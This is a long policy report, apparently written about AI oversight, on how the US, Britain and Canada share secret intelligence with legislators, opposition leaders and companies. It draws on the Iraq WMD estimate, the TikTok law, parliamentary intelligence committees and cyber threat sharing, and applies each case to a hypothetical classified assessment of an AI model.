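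The winner of the election is better placed to receive secret information. A 2004 law requires outgoing officials to prepare a classified summary of threats, major operations and pending military decisions for the president-elect as soon as possible after the vote. In 1960, Eisenhower decided case by case which subjects Kennedy could be briefed on. On 18 November, Dulles and his deputy Richard Bissell described the Cuban plans to Kennedy in Florida. They may have left out the most pessimistic view inside the CIA, that an exile invasion would fail unless American forces joined in. Five months later Kennedy let the invasion go ahead at the Bay of Pigs, and it failed.

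Former presidents also receive intelligence briefings as a courtesy, so that their successors can consult them. In February 2021 President Biden said that Donald Trump should not get these briefings because of his "erratic behavior". He questioned their value and said Trump might let something slip. In February 2025 Trump, back in office, stopped Biden's briefings. He wrote that Biden had set the precedent, and cited a prosecutor's remarks about Biden's poor memory.

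Biden and Trump each gave a security reason for cutting off a political rival. Trump had been careless with secrets in office, so Biden's worry was reasonable. But once Biden had withdrawn the courtesy from Trump, Trump could do the same to him at no legal risk. An opposition party that received AI assessments only by courtesy could lose them just as quickly, perhaps soon after criticising one.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

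In September 2002, the Bush administration was making its case for war against Iraq, but US intelligence agencies had produced no recent National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. Senators on the intelligence committee asked for one. Such estimates commonly take months, but the agencies finished this one in weeks. Congress received it on the evening of 1 October, according to NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*, and the House voted on the war nine days later.

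The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and mobile facilities for making germs, had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade. GPO's *Case Study*, a chapter from an official commission's report, summarises these findings. FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq* explains that the agencies also agreed Saddam Hussein was unlikely to give such weapons to terrorists unless he was attacked.

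Three parts of the government disagreed with important details:

- The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme.
- The Energy Department thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium, which was the main physical evidence for the nuclear claim.
- Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

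The second and third of these came from the people who knew most about the equipment, since the Energy Department's laboratories work on uranium enrichment and the Air Force flies drones. A reader told only what "most agencies" believed would not have known this.

On 4 October the CIA published an unclassified version. It mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not which ones or why. It also claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, although the State Department's analysts had expressly declined to conclude this. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found "striking differences". In the classified text, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information on Iraq's CW [chemical weapons] stockpile" before guessing at its size. The public version still gave a guess but left out the admission. The Senate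 Intelligence Committee picked out this change, among others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee criticised these systematic alterations more harshly than the mistakes caused by haste.

A government can easily mislead people this way without printing a false sentence, because readers cannot see what it has cut. The tearline directive's rule on keeping conclusions intact does not cover papers written for the public. If officials released only the main finding on Model X, they would need to include any doubts the testers had about it. Otherwise a legislator who read both versions would know that voters had been misled, but might not be allowed to tell them how.

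Bob Graham, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was in roughly that position. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* reports that he had read the estimate and voted against the war partly because of the dissents. After the public version came out, he pressed the CIA to release more. On 7 October its director, George Tenet, sent him a letter that declassified the judgment about terrorists. Graham could then quote it in the debate, but the details of the nuclear dispute stayed secret. The government released the estimate's key judgments only in July 2003, four months after the invasion, and a heavily censored version of the full text in June 2004, according to the National Security Archive.

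### How many members read it

Every member of Congress could read the full 92-page assessment, but only in a guarded room and without their staff. Aides who looked after the documents said no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary, according to a press report reposted by OODA Loop (2004).

A later survey by The Hill, reported in *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, found a higher number. Of the senators it contacted who had taken part in the vote, 22 said they had read the whole estimate beforehand, and the offices of 38 said their senators had not. The gap between six and 22 may have an innocent explanation, because members of the intelligence committee could have read their own committee's copy, and The Hill found few readers outside the committee. Some senators may also have remembered a briefing or the summary as the full text. By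 the time of the survey, the war was unpopular, and several senators who had voted for it were running for president.

Either figure means that most senators voted without reading it. They had ten days to read a long technical document with no expert to help, and many had attended briefings that seemed to cover the same ground. The summary did mention the State Department's dissent, but members had to read further to learn why the tubes mattered and who doubted the claims about them. If the NSA put the Model X assessment in the same kind of room on the same terms, most members probably wouldn't read it either. Letting each member bring one cleared expert might do more good than admitting another hundred members.

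The House authorised the war by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate by 77 to 23 early the next morning. American troops invaded in March 2003. Inspectors then spent more than a year searching, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a report of more than 500 pages on what had gone wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports its central finding, that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". A senator who had studied the whole estimate would have learned that the nuclear case was shaky, but would still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because no agency had dissented on those. To find that mistake, she would have needed the raw reports and several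 months with a staff to go through them, as the committee had in 2004.

### TikTok and the 50–0 vote

In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. Its supporters feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or to influence what they saw. On 7 March national security officials spoke to the committee in a classified session. The committee then approved the bill by 50 votes to none.

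A unanimous vote in a divided House is some evidence that the officials had a good case, since members of both parties had heard it and any of them could have objected. But all 50 had heard the same officials, and TikTok could not answer evidence it had never seen. The company had also just sent its users a message urging them to phone their representatives, and their calls swamped congressional offices on the day of the vote. Some members took the calls as proof of the app's power over Americans. Outsiders cannot tell how far the intelligence, rather than the calls, explains the unanimous vote.

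When more members heard the evidence, they disagreed about it. Officials briefed the whole House on 12 March. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said afterwards that "not a single thing" she had heard was unique to TikTok. The House passed the bill the next day by 352 to 65. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, voted against it. He had seen more of the secret material than almost anyone, and he didn't deny that foreign adversaries were a threat online. He objected that closing down media platforms is what those adversaries do. That judgment about free speech doesn't depend on classified facts, so voters could have weighed it as well as he could.

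Senators had their own briefing on 20 March. Afterwards Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called TikTok "a gun aimed at Americans' heads". He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked the Director of National Intelligence to declassify what they had heard, so that TikTok's users could understand the danger. Both senators supported the bill and had nothing to gain from embarrassing the agencies, but they thought the public needed to see more.

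Jacobs and Blumenthal may both have described the evidence accurately. In court that summer, the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. It argued that ByteDance had responded to Chinese demands to censor content elsewhere, and that China could do the same in America whenever it chose. If the briefings were similar, a member looking for present abuse would have found little in them, but one worried about a future crisis would have found a lot. A vague phrase like "serious threat" could have covered both. An AI assessment could divide its readers in the same way, because it can find that a model is able to do something without showing that anyone has used it to do so.

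FIRE's *TikTok v. Garland* recounts that Congress put a version of the bill into a foreign aid package, which Biden signed in April 2024. Combining the bill with aid gave members a further reason to vote for it, unrelated to TikTok.

### Secret evidence at the Supreme Court

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. The government gave the judges classified evidence that the other side's lawyers could not read. The appeals court agreed to decide on the public record alone, and upheld the law in December.

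The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to the secret evidence. He said there were ways to give opposing lawyers access and that American allies often used them, according to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about 'secret evidence' in TikTok case*. Britain, for example, appoints security-cleared lawyers who can challenge secret evidence on a person's behalf but are not allowed to discuss it with that person.

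A week later the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It relied mainly on the danger that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and it did not use the classified evidence. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch welcomed the decision not to use that evidence and wrote that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*, 2025). He also asked Congress or the committee that drafts rules for the federal courts to deal with the problem (Bloomberg Law, *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence*).

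The ruling weakens the government's case for so much secrecy. If the public record was enough to persuade nine justices, officials could presumably have used most of the same material to persuade the public before Congress voted. However, the justices deferred heavily to Congress's judgment about national security and ruled on whether the law was constitutional, which didn't require them to decide how likely the danger was. Their decision therefore can't serve as an independent check on what members of Congress heard in March.

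An AI company could face the same problem as TikTok. If Anthropic had sued over the restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, officials might have given the judge a classified assessment that Anthropic's lawyers could not see. Gorsuch's suggestion would let a cleared lawyer, and perhaps a cleared engineer, test that assessment without the whole company seeing it.

The government hardly enforced the TikTok law. Biden, who had signed it, said he would leave enforcement to his successor because the deadline fell on his last full day in office. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, postponed the deadline repeatedly while he looked for a buyer. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. By then Americans had used the app for another year under ownership that Congress had judged too dangerous. Trump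 had received advice from the same agencies, so either he found their evidence less alarming than Blumenthal did, or he cared more about the app's popularity.

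## Briefing opposition parties in Britain and Canada

A British opposition leader can win an election on a Thursday and become prime minister the next day, with responsibility for whatever the government has found out about dangerous AI models, whereas an American president-elect has more than two months to prepare. Britain and Canada both allow ministers to brief opposition politicians in confidence before they take office, and both have a committee of legislators who may read secrets. In Canada the main opposition leader refused the briefings, and the quarrel that followed exposed the system's weaknesses.

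### Privy Council terms

The Privy Council is a body of formal advisers to the British monarch. Its more than 700 members are appointed for life and include every cabinet minister and the leaders of the opposition parties. New members swear to keep secret the matters entrusted to them. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, this oath led to a convention by which members receive confidential briefings "on Privy Council terms", usually about national security.

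Opposition politicians have no right to a briefing, because the government of the day decides whether to offer one. The Privy Council's *General FAQs* explain that there is no formal guidance on the convention and that a politician may decline the invitation. If she accepts, the government treats her as having agreed to keep what she hears confidential.

In February 2025 an MP asked which topics ministers had offered to brief opposition figures on over the previous three years. Powell (2025), in *Privy Council*, replied as Leader of the House of Commons that the government did not hold this information centrally and that ministers decided case by case. Outsiders therefore can't check whether ministers brief their opponents regularly or only when it suits them. Even the American Gang of Eight procedure requires a record of who received a notice.

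A briefing can also keep an opponent quiet. In 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The following year a court banned anyone from reporting the leak or the ban itself. In December 2023 a minister briefed John Healey, then Labour's defence spokesman, and served him with the court order at the start of the meeting. Other members of the future Labour cabinet heard about the leak only after winning the July 2024 election. Healey, by then defence secretary, ended the secrecy a year later.

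The ban had a serious purpose, since the Taliban might have used the list to find people. But it also stopped Healey from publicly questioning ministers about the expensive resettlement scheme they were running in secret. The ban was a court order, which is much stricter than Privy Council terms, but a minister could partly silence the opposition in the same way with an ordinary briefing. If he told the opposition leader about Model X the night before a debate on AI, she might feel unable to raise a danger she had already planned to ask about.

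### The Intelligence and Security Committee

A few British legislators see secret material regularly. The Justice and Security Act 2013 provides for an Intelligence and Security Committee of nine members from both Houses of Parliament, none of whom may be ministers. The prime minister nominates the members after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair.

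The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists two Conservatives, from the largest opposition party, and one Liberal Democrat among the committee's nine members. Another member, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, is an engineer, which would help with a document like the Model X assessment. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for any member to disclose without authority what they learn. The two Conservatives therefore can't tell their party leader what they have read, so their membership does little to inform the opposition.

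The heads of the intelligence agencies can't refuse the committee information; only a secretary of state can. Under the Act, he may withhold sensitive material if national security requires it, or anything that he would properly keep from an ordinary select committee (the kind that examines each government department). Under the memorandum of understanding between the committee and the prime minister, ministers should use the second ground very rarely and must tell the committee whenever they withhold something. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023) includes the memorandum's terms.

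The Intelligence and Security Committee also has no right to demand information about ongoing operations. In a July 2025 reply to a former defence secretary, included in its *Statements*, the committee pointed out that it had often examined current operations with ministers' agreement. Testing an AI model would probably not count as an operation, but spying on a foreign laboratory that was building one would.

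### How a prime minister can delay a report

When the committee has drafted a report, the agencies check the facts and ask for redactions. They have to show how publication would do damage. If the committee rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the head of the agency must argue the case in person. Three asterisks mark each cut in the published text. The CIA's 2002 public paper on Iraqi weapons did not mark its omissions.

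The report then goes to the prime minister. If he decides, after consulting the committee, that any of it would prejudice the agencies' work, the committee must remove that material before publishing. Otherwise, the committee can publish once he confirms that nothing needs to be removed. By convention the committee asks for an answer within ten working days, but the Act sets no deadline.

Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia on 17 October 2019. He did not answer within the ten days, and on 6 November Parliament dissolved for an election. Johnson won it on 12 December and cleared the report the next day. But the dissolution had also ended the committee, and only a new one could publish the report. Parliament did not appoint one until July 2020. The government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition votes, and the Conservatives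 expelled him from their parliamentary group. The committee published the report within a week, nine months after Johnson had received it.

The report criticised the government for not having looked for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Voters in 2019 might have wanted to know that. The government maintained that it had followed the usual process, and there is no public proof that Johnson held the report back because of the election. But he could keep it from voters until after the election just by waiting, without objecting to anything in it.

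Reports can also be delayed without a scandal or an election. The committee sent its report on international intelligence partnerships to the prime minister on 6 September 2022. Britain had three prime ministers that autumn, and foreign partners asked for further cuts. The report was cleared on 20 July 2023, the day Parliament left for the summer, and the committee published it in December. If a report on Model X took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model before publication.

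The committee sometimes publishes no report. Its inquiry into cloud technologies, which began in May 2021, ended with a closed report. The prime minister told Parliament that he had received it on 5 January and that the government had sent a closed response on 6 March (Starmer, 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*). His three-sentence statement gave no findings. The committee's work on AI could easily end the same way, because it would also concern a technology the agencies use themselves.

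### Does the committee oversee the AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not an intelligence agency. The Intelligence and Security Committee's website lists the bodies the committee oversees. The list includes MI5, MI6, GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA) and several units in the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, but not the Institute.

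When the committee proposed a longer list in 2023, it asked to add two science department teams, which dealt with telecoms security and disinformation. It did not ask to add an AI body, perhaps because the government founded the Institute only that November. The committee could ask GCHQ about any help it gave with a test, but the Institute itself is outside the committee's remit as the government applies the memorandum.

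The Intelligence and Security Committee disagrees with that interpretation. In its latest annual report, it says it should oversee all intelligence and security activities across government, whether or not the memorandum names the body involved. It relies on a minister's promise, made during Parliament's debates on the 2013 Act, that it would oversee "substantively all" such work. The National Security Adviser told the committee's chair in January 2022 that the government did not feel bound by that promise.

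Nobody has updated the memorandum since 2013, although ministers have since moved much security work into ordinary departments. The committee describes the result as a "significant – and widening – gap" in oversight. The government says each department's select committee can oversee this work. In March 2023 the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote that nothing prevented any select committee from receiving classified information. But when a member of the House of Lords asked how members without a clearance could examine such material, a minister replied that "they obviously cannot".

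The minister was right about this. The Commons science committee can question the Institute's leaders in public, which is valuable, but it lacks the vetted staff and secure storage needed to read secrets routinely. If the Institute had a classified assessment of Model X, the science committee could not handle it properly, even though it oversees the Institute's department. The committee equipped to handle the document would have no recognised claim to see it.

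The committee would need more staff as well as a wider remit. In 2013 the government and the committee agreed on about 15 posts. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine, and the committee complained that it could not bring in specialists. The Cabinet Office also employs the committee's staff, who help to oversee parts of it.

Relations have since improved. In July 2025 the prime minister met the Intelligence and Security Committee for the first time in more than ten years, which the committee described as a reset (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The government has also agreed to provide more staff. In April 2026 Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, said it was reviewing the memorandum (*Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). Adding the Institute to the committee's remit would not take a new law. The prime minister and the committee can change the remit by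 exchanging letters, according to the committee's *Press Notice* (2023).

### What the Institute tells everyone

British legislators need secret access less than American ones do, because the Institute publishes many of its findings. It releases evaluations of particular models, the software it uses to run tests, and reports on longer-term trends. When it published early results in May 2024, it used the names of colours to conceal the identities of five models, but it now often names the models it tests.

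In April 2026 the Institute published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the Institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73 per cent of a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

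The Institute also explained that the test was limited because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Institute's published account is far more useful than the conflicting accounts of Mythos that reached the American public in June. An opposition MP could read it and question a minister about it the same afternoon, or show it to a computer scientist. As far as anyone knows, publishing those numbers has not helped a criminal.

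In the Model X example, the Institute published its main finding and an outline of the method. It left out the answers to its tests, any intelligence on who might want to use the model, and Anthropic's secrets. But the Institute also chooses what to publish. No statute requires it to publish anything, a developer can stop cooperating, and outsiders don't know how many assessments it has withheld. Ministers could order it to stop publishing, as White House officials reportedly did with its American counterpart.

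### Canada's committee and the unnamed parliamentarians

Canada set up its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians in 2017. It has up to eight MPs and three senators, all with Top Secret clearances, and at most five of the MPs may belong to the governing party. The prime minister chooses the members after consulting the other party leaders. Canada's AI safety institute, like Britain's, sits in an ordinary department. The Canadian committee may review national security work in any department, so it would have a better claim than the British committee to examine its own country's institute's tests.

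On 3 June 2024 the committee published a redacted report on foreign interference in Canadian politics. It wrote that some parliamentarians were, in the intelligence agencies' words, "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere. The public version did not name them, so every member of Parliament came under suspicion. Party leaders with the right clearance could read the full text.

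Elizabeth May, the leader of the Green Party, read the report and told reporters on 11 June that she was "vastly relieved". She had found no list of MPs who had been disloyal to Canada, although she thought the police should investigate one former MP. Two days later Jagmeet Singh, the leader of the New Democrats, said that reading it had left him "more alarmed". He believed that some MPs had knowingly helped foreign governments, and he called them traitors.

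May and Singh had read the same document but may have been looking for different things. May concentrated on whether sitting MPs had betrayed the country, while Singh counted any who had knowingly accepted foreign help. Neither could quote a passage to settle their disagreement, so the public could not tell who had read the report more accurately, and people who already trusted one of them had no reason to change their minds.

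### Why Pierre Poilievre refused

Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, never read the full report because he would not apply for the clearance. The dispute had started a year earlier. In May 2023 David Johnston, a former governor general whom Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had appointed to look into foreign interference, invited opposition leaders to read a secret annex to his findings. Poilievre and Yves-François Blanchet of the Bloc Québécois both declined. Blanchet called the offer a trap, but he changed his mind in 2024.

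In advice that the Foreign Interference Commission later made public, Canadian officials proposed that the prime minister offer to appoint opposition leaders to Canada's Privy Council. The leaders could hear material classified up to Secret after they took the oath, received a security briefing and signed a confidentiality agreement. A leader who did not want to join the council could request a clearance instead. The Canadian offer was more formal than the British convention, which involves no signature or vetting.

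Poilievre argued that a clearance would silence him, because he could be prosecuted for revealing secret material he had read, and the government would have a say in what the leader of the opposition could discuss. His worry was reasonable. If he suspected something from newspaper reports, heard it confirmed in a briefing and then repeated it, he might have to prove that his suspicion came from the newspapers. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell him to drop the subject. Tom Mulcair, who had led the New Democrats before Singh, thought Poilievre was right to refuse.

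A British case supports him. In July 2023 Theresa Villiers, a member of the Intelligence and Security Committee, withdrew from its inquiry into Iran. The committee explained that she regularly made public statements on Iran and was mindful of the constraints the inquiry would place on them. Her party, the Conservatives, was in government, so she had no obvious reason to suspect a trap.

Poilievre's opponents replied that May and Singh had held press conferences about the report after reading it, and that he could have done the same and kept criticising the government's public record. They also argued that he needed the information as a party leader. He approves his party's candidates, and if a foreign state was helping one of them, he could not act on intelligence that nobody was allowed to show him.

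May and Singh could state a general opinion but not the evidence for it, so their example is less helpful than it looks. An opposition leader who says only "I am alarmed" does not hold the government to account very well. Poilievre couldn't give the evidence either, because he had not seen it. By refusing to see it, he stayed free to speculate but gave up the chance to find out whether he was right.

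### Trudeau's testimony

On 16 October 2024 Trudeau testified under oath to a public inquiry into foreign interference. He said he had the names of current and former Conservative parliamentarians and candidates who were involved in foreign interference or at high risk of it. He had told Canada's intelligence service to try to warn Poilievre. Trudeau said that because Poilievre had no clearance, nobody with power in the Conservative Party could know the names and act on them. When a lawyer for the Conservatives questioned him, he agreed that he had also seen names from other parties, including his own.

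Poilievre accused Trudeau of lying and challenged him to publish all the names. He pointed out that his chief of staff had received classified briefings, and said that no official had told either of them about any Conservative who had knowingly taken part in foreign interference. He argued that the intelligence service could lawfully warn him about a particular threat even if he did not have a full clearance.

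The testimony supported arguments on both sides. A party leader clearly ought to know if a foreign state has influence over some of his candidates. But Trudeau had used a little secret intelligence against a rival who could not check it, and he disclosed that there were names from his own party only because a lawyer asked. A prime minister could likewise claim that secret tests had proved the opposition's AI policy dangerous, and an opposition leader without access to the assessment could not rebut him.

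### What the Hogue inquiry found

Trudeau testified before the Foreign Interference Commission, led by Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge of the Quebec Court of Appeal. In June 2024 the House of Commons had voted 294 to 2 to ask her to look into the claims about parliamentarians. She could read the underlying intelligence and question the people who had produced it.

In her final report, published on 28 January 2025, Hogue said she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. A few parliamentarians had shown poor judgment or had troubling relationships with foreign officials, but she found no sign that they were conspiring with foreign states against Canada. She also said that some findings in the committee's report were more definite than the intelligence could support and that some details were wrong.

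On this evidence, May had described the secret text more accurately than Singh, though errors in the text were partly to blame. The committee's members had clearances, staff and years of experience, and they still overstated what they had read. A party leader with a few hours in a secure reading room had little chance of noticing the overstatement. The public waited almost eight months for a reliable answer, which came only because a judge with full access was free to publish her conclusions.

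Hogue recommended that the government encourage every leader of a party in the House of Commons to get a Top Secret clearance soon after becoming leader. She did not propose to make clearance compulsory.

Poilievre did not follow her advice before the next election. In March 2025, during the campaign, the *Globe and Mail* reported an allegation that Indian agents had tried to help him in the 2022 Conservative leadership race. The newspaper's source said the intelligence service had no evidence that Poilievre knew of this, and had not told him because he lacked a clearance. Poilievre replied that he had won fairly and would not let the Liberals gag him. Mark Carney, who had replaced Trudeau as prime minister, called his refusal to get a clearance irresponsible.

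The Conservatives lost the election in April, though voters were thinking mostly about Donald Trump's tariffs and his threats to annex Canada. In January 2026, 87 per cent of Conservative members voted to keep Poilievre as leader, so his party, at least, did not punish him for the refusal.

### The two systems compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the recipients | What they may say afterwards | If they disagree with the government |
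|---|---|---|---|
| British briefing on Privy Council terms | Ministers, case by case | Nothing they learned in confidence | They can oppose the policy, without using what they heard |
| British committee | The prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints | What the prime minister clears for publication | They can publish criticism, once he has cleared it |
| Canadian briefing for party leaders | The government makes the offer, and the leader must accept its conditions | A general opinion, without classified details | They can say so, but can't prove it |
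| Canadian committee | The prime minister, after consulting party leaders | What remains after the prime minister's redactions | They can publish criticism, without the parts he removes |

In all four cases the executive has a large say in who sees the secret information. The British committee is the most independent of the four because Parliament votes on its members and they choose their own chair, which is how Lewis defeated the government's candidate.

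The two countries differ more over what happens to a legislator who reveals a secret in Parliament. In Britain the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects speeches in Parliament, much as the American Constitution protects those in Congress, although a committee member who used this protection to reveal a secret would surely lose her place on the committee. In Canada, the 2017 law prevents committee members who disclose secrets from using parliamentary privilege as a defence, even for what they say in the chamber. An Ontario appeal court upheld this rule in 2024, and the law professor who had challenged it appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada.

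Members of either committee can still resign or protest. In 2018 the British committee was investigating how Britain's agencies had treated detainees after September 2001, and the government would not let it question officers who had been involved at the time. The committee ended the inquiry early and said publicly that it could not reach a full account on those terms. This embarrassed ministers without revealing a secret, but the committee still could not question the officers.

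In 2026 the House of Commons tried a different way of settling such disputes. On 4 February it demanded the government's papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. Ministers would normally decide what to remove from such papers before publication, but the motion required them to send any material they wanted to withhold on grounds of national security or foreign relations to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) reports that the committee agreed on a procedure with the Cabinet Office and made its first ruling on 5 March. Ministers had proposed one redaction in one document, and the committee directed them to make it.

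One ruling is not much evidence, but it suggests that ministers had little to fear from letting the committee decide. The Commons could use the same procedure to demand the Institute's assessment of Model X without waiting for a new memorandum. The motion would need a majority, however, and a majority government can usually defeat it.

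## How governments have shared secret threat information with competing companies

Governments share secret threat information with companies because private firms own most of the networks that foreign hackers attack, and officials can't repair a network they don't run. American agencies have passed secret warnings to companies for almost two decades, often to several competing firms.

### How the secret reaches a company

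Officials can give a company's employees security clearances. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency maintained 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general (an internal watchdog). Because vetting is slow, the FBI sometimes grants short-term access after an abbreviated background check, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of several departments. Chief executives who went to Washington for secret briefings around 2010 received one-day top-secret clearances.

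A cleared employee often can't use what she learns, because the colleagues who run the company's network have no clearance. Officials therefore also send companies unclassified versions of the intelligence, much like tearlines. The Treasury, for example, has its intelligence office verify intelligence about threats to banks, then sends the banks an unclassified version. A bank usually needs only a cyber threat indicator, a small technical detail such as the internet address an attacker is using. It can block the address without knowing how an agency found it.

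Many threat indicators come from companies that hackers have already attacked. Officials remove the victim's name before they warn anyone else, since few companies would report a break-in if their customers and rivals could find out.

Industries also run their own warning bodies, known as information sharing and analysis centres. American banks founded theirs in 1999. A centre collects warnings from its members and the government and sends them to everyone else in the industry, often with a colour code showing how widely recipients may forward them.

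### The Pentagon and its contractors

The Pentagon began sharing threat information with a small group of defence contractors in 2007, after hackers had stolen military data from contractors' networks. When a participating company finds an intruder in its network, it reports the intrusion to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and can send a copy of the malicious software. Analysts compare the attack with other attacks and with intelligence, then write a warning for the other participants, some of which bid against the victim for contracts.

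Under the Pentagon's rules, the government has to protect the victim's name and other details that could identify the company, such as a description of the weapons project or the location of the factory. Analysts should therefore leave these details out of the warning. Other contractors can still act on it, because they don't need to know who was attacked to use the attacker's internet address.

The Pentagon opened the programme to all contractors with suitable clearances in 2012. In 2024 it also admitted companies that handle its sensitive unclassified information but have no clearances. IC OIG found that the Pentagon shared no classified indicators with the private sector in 2023 or 2024. The Pentagon instead ran an unclassified portal for contractors.

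A 2011 experiment tested how useful the secret information was. The NSA gave internet providers classified signatures (patterns that identify an attack). The providers used them to filter contractors' traffic, which protected the contractors without showing them the secrets. Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the experiment for the Pentagon. According to the *Washington Post*, the filters caught 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two were caught because of NSA data that the companies did not already have.

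The contractors in the experiment were mostly large companies with good security teams, so smaller ones might have gained more. But the government's later experience was similar. Homeland Security took over the service and offered it to other industries, then shut it down in December 2023. According to IC OIG, the cybersecurity agency had concluded that any assumed successes from classified indicators didn't justify the technology and staff costs.

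### The Enduring Security Framework

The Enduring Security Framework brought intelligence officials together with the heads of large technology and defence companies. According to KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012), it began at the end of 2008 and the executives came to Washington two or three times a year. Officials described some of the NSA's own cyberweapons to them, because an enemy might steal the weapons or build similar ones.

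In spring 2010 an official told the executives, "We can turn your computer into a brick." American researchers had studied a design flaw in firmware, the low-level software that makes a computer's hardware work, and found that an attacker could use a false update to make the machine permanently useless. The manufacturers knew about the flaw but had not realised that anyone could use it to destroy a computer, and they changed their designs.

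A booklet by the Enduring Security Framework (2024) dates the firmware project from September 2010 to June 2011. Anne Neuberger, the programme's first chief, says in it that the companies protected millions of machines from "an imminent threat". KUNC's sources described the danger more cautiously, as something an adversary could conceivably do, and reported no damage. Outsiders can't tell whether a foreign government was about to use the flaw. The repair was probably worth making either way, and the secret briefing seems to have persuaded companies to make it.

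The NSA later released emails that show how it used these briefings. In June 2012 its director, Keith Alexander, invited Google's Eric Schmidt to a session on mobile phones in a secure building near San Jose airport. According to the emails (Schmidt and Alexander 2012), people from companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft had already agreed on a set of security principles. Officials planned to brief the chief executives on the classified threat and "seek their commitment" to go ahead. So the secret information was used mainly to persuade the executives, who controlled the budget, after the engineers had largely settled what to do.

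This method worked for a problem that a few companies could fix. Alexander named Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft as the main industry participants in the firmware work, and together they had great influence over how computers were built. Smaller manufacturers were not at the briefing, but they could follow the guidelines on protecting firmware that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in April 2011.

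### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress tried to spread threat information much more widely with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share indicators and defensive measures (ways of detecting or stopping an attack) with the government and each other. Sharing is voluntary, and a company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system in which members' computers exchange unclassified indicators in real time.

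The Act removes several reasons for a company's lawyers to object:

- **Liability.** Nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator if it followed the Act's rules.
- **Public disclosure.** Indicators that a company gives the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the company keeps its legal protection for any trade secrets in them.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help against a cyber threat without breaking antitrust law, which normally restricts cooperation between rivals.

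Even with the antitrust exemption, competitors may not fix prices, divide up a market, organise a boycott, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition. Federal antitrust officials had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, because an attacker's address doesn't reveal a company's prices, and Congress later wrote that view into law.

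A decade after the Act passed, the Justice Department told the inspectors general that some companies still believed sharing information could raise competitive and legal issues, including antitrust ones. They may have misunderstood the law, but rivals also find it hard to keep a conversation strictly within the exemption, since a discussion of who is under attack can easily turn into one about customers.

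The government cited this 2015 Act when it refused to release its AI framework. The Act's protection from public disclosure fits information that companies submit about attacks much better than it fits a set of rules that officials wrote themselves.

### Is the Act still in force?

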